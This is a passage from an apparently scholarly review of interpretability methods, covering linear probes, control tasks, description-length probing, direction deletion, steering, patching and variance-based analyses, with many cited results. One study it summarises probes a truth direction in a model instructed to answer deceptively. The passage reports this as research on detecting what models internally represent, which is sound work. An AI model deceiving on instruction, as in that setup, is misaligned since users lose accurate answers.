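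Probes of language models give similar results. ELMo, a language model from 2018, starts with a vector for each word and then has two layers that take the context into account. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on the first of these layers and 96.6% on the second. They reached 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, so most of the accuracy comes from the identity of the word.

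If a probe decodes a feature much better after training, then training has made the feature more accessible, but perhaps only as a by-product of something else. A small improvement is even harder to interpret. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, training could add at most two percentage points to the probe's accuracy, even though the network had to report the feature.

### Control tasks and selectivity

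Hewitt and Liang proposed testing the probe on a task that has nothing to do with language. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Love" might always be an adverb and "table" always a verb. A probe can solve this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined the *selectivity* of a probe as

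selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular method of regularising probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

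Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. For linear probes, the results were:

| Source of the activity | Accuracy on parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Judged by probe accuracy alone, the second layer looks worse than the first and hardly better than an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe on that layer must rely more on properties that emerged during training.

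Hewitt and Liang also found what may be a real case of a probe combining features, as in *ab*. The MLP probe often mislabelled the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesised that the MLP had detected signs of plurality and of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP was still more accurate overall, so the way to fix such mistakes was to use a better probe. They were assuming that the aim is to predict the labels, which is not the aim of someone studying ELMo.

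Their other objections to control tasks are stronger. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises probes that are good at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great deal. They proposed comparing the activity with a simplified version of itself, such as a context-free vector for the same word. By this measure, BERT held more information about parts of speech than the simple vectors did in only five of eleven languages. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two kinds of control almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

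Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity throughout the training of two models. For two properties of a word's place in the grammatical structure of a sentence, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. These properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so memorising a random label for each word was easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective in the study by that measure, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the conflict to the assumption that a control task measures only the probe. Activity that makes words easy to identify can also improve accuracy on the control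 task.

Random labels for words make little sense if the feature belongs to a whole sentence or to a step in a chain of reasoning. Researchers have to work out what a probe could exploit in each case:

- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from unsuccessful reasoning states. A probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state was, so the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.
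- *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model has seen test questions in training. It requires a control with random labels and also the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

In the two-feature network, selectivity cannot distinguish the used feature from the unused one. If each of the four inputs gets a random label, a linear probe scores 100% on fourteen of the sixteen possible labellings and 75% on the other two, which averages 96.9%. Its selectivity is therefore 3.1 points for both *a* and *b*. Selectivity does show the problem with the quadratic probe, which can fit all sixteen labellings and so has zero selectivity for *ab*.

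### Measuring the effort of decoding

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. In the paper's setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

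One version, the online code, charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a small block of labels without any help, and both of them train a probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | hidden states),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the feature, the later blocks cost little. Another version charges directly for the precision with which Alice must specify the probe's weights.

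Voita and Titov tried both versions on ELMo and got similar results. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But in the version that counts the probe's weights, the real labels took 163 kilobits to send and the random ones took 267. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Description length also showed a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks. In another experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with a partly randomised one, while the description lengths were 209 and 273 kilobits.

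This measure improves on accuracy, but a feature can be easy to decode because it is prominent, even if the network doesn't use it. The first unit of the two-feature network varies three times as widely as the second, so a probe needs only a third of the weight to predict *a* as confidently as *b*. A code that uses more bits for larger weights would therefore give *a*, the unused feature, the shorter description.

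### Information that a limited reader can use

Under Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, information counts as present even if recovering it would take unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

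The paper therefore defines information relative to a set *V* of possible readers, such as all linear probes:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*).

*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any reader in *V* can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average log loss without access to *X*. If *V* includes every possible reader, the difference *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the ordinary mutual information between *X* and *Y*.

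For linear readers, the hidden state (3*a*, *b*) contains 1 bit of usable information about *a*, 1 bit about *b* and 0 bits about *ab*. The rule that gets three of the four cases right doesn't raise the figure for *ab*, because a reader that gave the rule's predictions a probability above one half would lose at least as much on the fourth case as it gained on the other three. If the network had another layer with a unit that computed *ab*, the usable information about *ab* would rise from 0 bits to 1 in that layer. The ordinary mutual information with *ab* would be 1 bit in both layers.

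The 2020 paper describes computation in such cases as creating usable information and violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful account, in which the inequality still holds for mutual information and processing only makes existing information easier to use.

This definition is the best answer to the argument that every layer contains the same information, because layers differ greatly in what a limited reader can extract from them. It also makes clear that each result depends on the choice of *V*. A researcher who chooses linear readers assumes something about how the rest of the network reads the layer. Even if that assumption is right, the definition is based on the best reader in *V*, whereas a trained network contains one particular reader. In the two-feature network, that reader uses only the second number.

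### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have relied on the same inference from decoding. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the *decoder's dictum*: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. By their definition, patterns represent information only if the brain uses it, so under the dictum, decoding is also strong evidence of use.

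The case for the dictum, as they reconstruct it, depends on linear classifiers. If brain areas pass on information in patterns of activity, other areas must be able to read those patterns. A single neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear classifier can stand in for a downstream neuron, and whatever it can decode should be available to the brain. Nobody defends the dictum for powerful nonlinear classifiers, because they could extract almost anything.

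Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, meaning that they will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Classifiers can use voxels in the primary visual cortex, V1, to distinguish the orientations of lines a person is viewing. But the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation, and researchers disagree about what signal the classifiers use.

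Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet in an fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Someone relying on decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1 is the area specialized for motion.

A defender might also ask for a link to behaviour. Williams and colleagues could decode a shape's category from two visual areas, but decoding in only one of them depended on whether the participant answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence but not as sufficient, because an area can predict behaviour without contributing to it, like the neighbouring area in Pohl and colleagues' apple example. They prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. In some experiments, for example, people categorised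 an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary.

The problem with voxels comes from the measuring instrument, so it does not apply to artificial networks, where a researcher can read every activation exactly. But the objection about greed still applies, because a linear probe will find *a* in the two-feature network even without measurement error.

### Easy to read, but by whom?

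The defence of the dictum is stronger for artificial networks than for brains. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant, as a linear probe does before its final step. So if a linear probe can recover a feature, a single unit in the next layer could too. Alain and Bengio found that the classes a network was learning to distinguish became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. They attributed this to the final layer, which can only make linear distinctions, so the earlier layers must put the information in a form it can use.

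Linear decodability has some value as evidence. If a feature is hard to decode linearly from the input but easy to decode from later layers, the network has transformed the input in a way that makes the feature more accessible. If the output is a thresholded weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and no linear probe can recover a feature from that layer, then the output cannot correctly indicate the feature. A probe's failure on an earlier layer shows much less, because later layers may still compute the feature from the information there.

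However, the defence shows only that a later unit *could* read the feature. A successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses a feature if probes often succeed on unused features too. If linear probes recovered 99% of the features that a network uses and 90% of those it doesn't, success would raise the odds of use by only a tenth. Nobody knows these proportions for language models in general, but the results of Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that the proportion for unused features can be high. Studies that compare decodability with use give mixed results. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with features that had short description lengths. He also cites one by Tamkin and colleagues in which the features that probes decoded well were often not those that mattered when the model was trained further.

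*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using probes to establish that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses, but advises against using a probe alone to claim that a model uses a feature. In the two-feature network, the output weights show that the output does not depend on *a*. In a large model, information can reach the output by too many routes to check the weights this way, so researchers instead remove the decoded information from the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

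## Experiments that compare decodable with used information

Researchers test whether a network uses decoded information by altering the network's activity along the direction given by the probe's weights. These experiments have repeatedly found features that probes read easily but that seem not to affect behaviour. Some of these findings are sound, but others come from interventions that left the information in place.

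### Deleting a direction

Let *ŵ* be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The number *h*·*ŵ* is the position of the hidden state *h* along the probe's direction, and subtracting that component gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*.

Researchers ablate a direction *ŵ* by subtracting the state's component along it. Every input then has position zero along *ŵ*, and the rest of the state stays the same. To ablate a whole subspace, they choose perpendicular unit vectors that span it and subtract the component along each one.

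In the two-feature network, the direction for *a* is (1, 0). Deleting it turns the state (3*a*, *b*) into (0, *b*), and the output is still *b* for all four inputs. Deleting the direction for *b*, (0, 1), turns the state into (3*a*, 0). The second number then no longer depends on the input, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

Researchers also change information instead of deleting it. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction *ŵ* to the activity *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + *λŵ*, to push the output towards a chosen answer. *Activation patching*, an interchange intervention, overwrites part of the activity with the matching activity from another input. Deleting a component tests whether it is necessary for the answer, while steering and patching test whether changing it is enough to change the answer.

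### Amnesic probing

In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues reported that probes can recover linguistic properties from models whose training task did not require those properties. But a property that a task doesn't require may still influence a model's answers, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. After one direction is deleted, a new probe can often read the same property from others, so they used *iterative nullspace projection*. They trained a linear classifier, deleted its directions, trained another classifier on what remained, and continued until the newest classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's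 last layer gave the right word about 94% of the time when the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
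| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries accurately, yet deleting that information did not hurt the model's word predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt them a lot, and the errors were consistent with that loss. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Deleting information about grammatical relations also hurt predictions, but the result is hard to interpret because deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with the effect of deletion, although six data points are few for measuring a correlation.

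The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and deleted phrase-boundary information from the middle layers, accuracy fell somewhat. BERT may therefore use this information early and retain it afterwards without using it.

### Where in the network a feature matters

A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for each position in its input and moves information between positions through attention. In a vision transformer, the positions are image patches plus one extra, the CLS token, from which the network computes its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, and it made no errors on new images. They then patched activity between pairs of images, for example one with two shapes and a copy with one shape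 erased.

One of their patches involved a shape that was present in both images. If its hidden state described only that shape, moving the state from one run to the other should have changed nothing. In the middle layers, however, the move changed the answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes trained to read the total count gave a very different picture of which states mattered:

| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
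|---|---|---|
| Patches with a shape | Weakly decodable, but patching changes the answer | Over 90% decodable, but patching has no effect |
| CLS token | Over 90% decodable, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

Probes succeed on some states that do not appear to influence the count and fail on some middle-layer states that do, so a researcher who looked only where probes succeed would have missed those middle-layer states. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, which would undo a patch made there. In the last layer, patching a shape could not have had an effect, because no later attention step connects it to the CLS token.

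The weak decoding in the middle layers is harder to interpret. A patch transfers the entire hidden state at a position, while the probe tests for the count in a single format. The patches also tended to shift the answer without producing the right total. When Huang and Chang reduced an image from three shapes to one and restored the state of the remaining shape, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. These states may hold partial evidence about the count, which would explain both the weak decoding and the effect of patching.

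The place of the intervention also matters in language-like tasks. In a sequence of nested brackets such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on such sequences. Their probes predicted the nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure with a correlation of 0.35. Deleting the depth directions had almost no effect. The results for distance, and for an intervention on attention, were:

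| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Delete 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Block attention from a closing bracket to its partner | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the network's attention probably uses depth and distance to find the matching bracket. Attention compares a *query* vector, computed from the current position, with *key* vectors computed from other positions. When they deleted the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98. The probes read states from the final block, after the attention step that finds the matching bracket, so a deletion there would come too late to affect that step and could not show whether it uses depth and distance.

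### Strong decoding with limited control

In other experiments, the probe's direction affects behaviour, but much less than you would expect from the probe's accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, then had it judge factual statements "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

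To split the probe's direction into parts, Tiwari and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries:

*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ is a dictionary direction, and *f*ᵢ is its strength for the current input, which is zero for most entries. The probe's reading is then approximately Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ), so an entry contributes a lot only if it is both active and aligned with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the entries by alignment alone, and also by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in *f*ᵢ. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 entries in common. They then deleted sets of 16 entries:

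| What they deleted | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Entries high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Entries most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Entries to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random entries | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses this direction, unlike feature *a*. But the probe's weights are not a reliable guide to how much each part matters. Aligned entries that are rarely active can't have much effect, but this doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Deleting the most aligned entries removed more than twice as much of the hidden state as deleting the entries high in both rankings, yet it flipped fewer answers.

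The direction's role is also not entirely clear. In a test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results fit both the loss of a signal for truth and a general push towards the word "False".

The amount of control can differ widely between models even when probes do well on all of them. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as Paris being part of France. They estimated a linear map from a model's state for the smaller concept to its state for the larger one, and used the inverse of the map to obtain a direction for "part of France", "part of Germany" and so on. Decoding succeeded if the correct direction matched the state for "Paris" best. To steer the model, they subtracted the direction for France and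 added the one for Germany at every layer, and counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the results for two of their four models:

| Model and test | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, decoding | 76% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, steering | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B, decoding | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
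| Qwen3 14B, steering | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. On Llama 3.1 8B they succeeded 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the estimated directions. Shuffling the labels at test time reduced decoding accuracy to below 2% in all four models. Successful edits could also change related predictions to match. After an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia.

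Sakata and colleagues then estimated directions in one domain and tested them in another. Decoding often remained fairly accurate, but steering became much less effective and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. A linear decoder can evidently rely on cues that the domains share, while the model's predictions depend more on directions specific to each domain. Qwen3 14B may still use the hierarchy despite its low scores, through directions that the method did not find.

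### Readability and control during training

Pythia is a family of language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved at various points in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Xun scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probes scored at least 0.99 at every size from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. The models' own answers developed much later. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.53 to 0.97 over training.

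Xun then steered along the probe's direction and measured how far the correct answer's score moved relative to that of the best wrong answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Of the other five effects, four were negative, all within the first 2,000 training steps, and one was positive. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance. Xun concluded that information becomes readable long before it becomes causally effective, and that larger models do not close the gap.

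A second study of Pythia had quite different results. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the models six pairs of names and words, then some distracting text and a question about one of the names. Whenever a probe disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, this corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end, when a push of the same size in a wrong direction corrected 7.7%. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the share of errors corrected rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

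The size of the edits may explain part of the disagreement. Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits were half as long as the hidden state, while Xun's main results used edits of length 1. By the end of training, the hidden states of Xun's largest model typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, more than twice the length of the edit. But Xun also tried other strengths and found equally flat results. The two studies also used different tasks and constructed their directions differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

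Even the rise in successful corrections has more than one possible cause, because the probe's guesses improved during training. At step 8,000, steering the smaller model towards the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while steering it towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. The layer therefore already responded strongly to steering towards the true answer. At step 1,000, it had hardly responded to such steering, which corrected 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for a random direction.

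### Answers that the output does not give

A probe sometimes finds the right answer in a model's hidden state while the model gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes only on questions about cause and effect that agree with common sense. They then tested the probes on 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" was right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

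Scores depended heavily on the form of the question. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 26.3% with ordinary yes-or-no questions and 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, so the model can use the information in the prompt, at least in some formats. The comparison with the probes is less reliable because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the labels in this test partly coincided with the format of the question.

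They also intervened on the same model in three ways:

- Deleting the direction. For 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in which event was the cause, this removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's predictions. Deleting a random direction removed none of it.
- Swapping one number. Replacing only the state's position along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.
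- Replacing the whole state. Copying the full hidden state at the last word of the prompt from a matching common-sense question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers.

The deletion suggests that the model uses the direction when it distinguishes cause from effect, although Ding and Zhang measured this on common-sense questions and did not measure accuracy. The full replacement shows that the layer can still change the answer. But it also transfers everything else in the state, so it doesn't show that the probe's direction is responsible.

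When a model answers wrongly but a probe finds the correct label in its hidden state, the label may still be recoverable from the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha constructed an example. Suppose the correct label *Z* is 0 or 1, and the network gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0. Whenever this is wrong, a probe on the hidden state can find the right label, but the label can also be read from the second score, which is −1 if *Z* is 1 and −2 if *Z* is 0. The information is lost only when the network chooses the label with the highest score.

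They tested for this at the last checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model by training one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the scores of the candidate answers. The two decoders did about equally well on 193 errors, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). They found no sign that the model lost information between its last hidden state and its scores, although the decoders had only 20 training examples per answer.

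### What a null result shows

Deleting the first unit gave the right answer about *a* partly because that unit held the only trace of it. No probe can recover *a* from the state (0, *b*), so the unchanged output shows that the network doesn't need *a*. In large networks, researchers can seldom be sure that a deletion has removed every trace of a variable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem using a state that holds a feature *y* twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first number, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second number without error. If the network also reads the second number, its output doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use *y*.

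Jiang trained four-layer networks of five architectures on simple tasks such as parity, which means reporting at each point in a string of bits whether the number of ones so far is odd. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe usually did as well as the first. In Mamba networks, the parity probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after retraining. On parity and a second task about permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

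The reversal is large, but in these tasks the decoded feature was also the required answer, so the networks had to carry it to the output. The tasks are a good test of the method because the correct result is known. However, we can't use them to estimate how often a null result is wrong for a feature that a network doesn't need.

Even thorough deletion can leave behind information that the network uses. In one of Jiang's Mamba runs, 23 directions were deleted from the last layer. A new linear probe then read parity with 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, yet the network still solved the task. Everything that reaches the output passes through that layer, so the altered state must still have contained parity in a form that the linear probe missed.

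Other parts of the network can also hold copies of the information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found a second route in a small transformer trained to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run, accuracy fell to chance when they blocked this attention in both layers, but not when they blocked it in the second layer alone.

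A deletion experiment can also miss real use simply because the probe's direction is badly estimated. Suppose the first unit of the two-feature network is always 0, so that the state is (0, *b*), and the probe's direction is off by 10 degrees. The probe still decodes *b* perfectly. Deleting its direction leaves about (−0.17*b*, 0.03*b*). The second number still has the same sign as *b*, so the output doesn't change, even though *b* is the only thing the network uses.

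*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction associated with capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer. In two models, where the probes scored 0.632 and 0.710, deleting the direction changed nothing. In a third, where the probe scored 0.778, deleting it reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest probe was significantly better than chance, so a statistically significant probe score did not guarantee that deleting the direction would affect the model's behavior. Three models are too few to establish how high a score must be before deletion has an effect.

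An edit can also be too small to change the output. For example, changing (3, −1) to (3, −0.5) leaves the two-feature network's output at −1. Xun's steering edits may also have been too small, especially since the largest effect in the study, 0.016, was below the noise level for the two largest models. Ding and Zhang call their result from swapping one number a "finite-power null", meaning that their sample and the size of the edit don't support a stronger conclusion.

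Retraining the probe after an intervention is an easy way to detect information that the intervention failed to remove. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a deletion that left the target information almost fully decodable in one layer, with probe scores between 0.91 and 1.00. The paper therefore calls the lack of a behavioural effect "uninterpretable rather than negative".

The null results above differ in how many of these explanations they exclude:

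| Null result | Leftover copies | Wrong direction | Edit too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues: phrase boundaries in the last layer | Linear copies excluded | Excluded for linear probes | Excluded |
| Huang and Chang: patches with a shape in the final layers | Excluded only in the very last layer | Excluded, since they replaced whole states | Excluded |
| Sharma and colleagues: depth and distance | Not excluded, and attention appears to use them | Partly excluded by deleting more directions | Excluded by varying the strength |
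| Xun: steering during training | Not excluded | Not excluded | Partly excluded by varying the strength |
| Ding and Zhang: swapping one number | Not excluded | Partly excluded, since deletion had a large effect | Not excluded |

The phrase-boundary result is the strongest of these for a language model, but it covers only linearly readable information in one layer of BERT. The experiments better support a more modest claim, that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how much the output will change when someone alters what the probe reads. This is enough to reject the first linking assumption as a general rule. To show that a particular model ignores a particular feature, a researcher also has to show that the intervention removed that feature.

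## Variance as a measure of importance

Probing and deletion both require a researcher to name a feature in advance, such as part of speech or nesting depth. Researchers who don't know which features a network uses often start with whatever makes its activity differ most between inputs. This relies on the second linking assumption, that the more of the variance in activity a feature explains, the more it matters to the computation.

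### How common methods favour variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions, called components, by how much the activity varies along them, with each direction at right angles to the ones before it. Researchers usually keep the first few components and drop the rest. In the two-feature network, keeping only the first component retains 90% of the variance but deletes *b*, so accuracy falls to 50%.

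Regression onto activity reverses the direction of a probe, because it predicts the activity from the feature. Neuroscientists use it on brain recordings, with either task features or the activity of an artificial network as the predictor. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by a feature *f* as

*R*² = 1 − E‖*W f*(*I*) − *φ*(*I*)‖² / E‖*φ*(*I*)‖².

Here *φ*(*I*) is the activity for input *I* minus the average activity, *W* is the best linear predictor, and E is the average over inputs. They fitted *W* on one set of inputs and calculated *R*² on another. In the two-feature network, the best prediction from *a* is (3*a*, 0). This leaves 1 of the 10 units of variance unexplained, so *R*² is 0.9 for *a*. The same calculation gives 0.1 for *b*.

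Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state *h* as a sum *ĥ* = Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ of a few dictionary directions, have a less obvious preference for variance. A common version minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ,

where the strengths *z*ᵢ cannot be negative and *λ* sets the penalty for using them. The first term is the reconstruction loss. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that it favours high-variance features, because the autoencoder loses more by leaving them out. In the two-feature network, omitting *a* costs 9 and omitting *b* costs 1. Suppose the dictionary has one direction of length 1 for each value of each feature. The best strength for a component of size *s* is then *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. As *λ* rises, *b* disappears at *λ* = 2, while *a* survives until *λ* = 6.

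PCA and sparse autoencoders are closely related. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, notes that PCA minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction loss if the encoder and decoder are both linear.

### Equal roles, unequal variance

Suppose the two-feature network had a second output, the sign of the first number. Both features would then have the same computational role, but *a* would still explain 90% of the variance.

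Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks can develop a similar imbalance. In their central experiment, each input was a list of 32 binary values (an appendix says 64), and a multilayer perceptron had to report two features:

- Easy: the value of one input, *A*.
- Hard: (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2, which is 1 if an odd number of these four other inputs are 1.

The remaining inputs were noise. The researchers copied the easy input across four units so that both features involved the same number of units, though a single copy gave similar results. The network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and a separate output for each feature.

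The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much more slowly. By the end of training, its outputs for both features were perfectly accurate on new inputs. But Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained only around 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

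To check that the network used both signals, the researchers intervened on one trained network. For each feature, they subtracted the activity that the regression predicted when the feature was absent from the activity it predicted when the feature was present. They added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector from the network's activity. Moving far enough along the easy vector flipped the network's answer about the easy feature for every test input and changed none of its answers about the hard feature. The hard vector likewise flipped only the hard answers, unless the change was extremely large.

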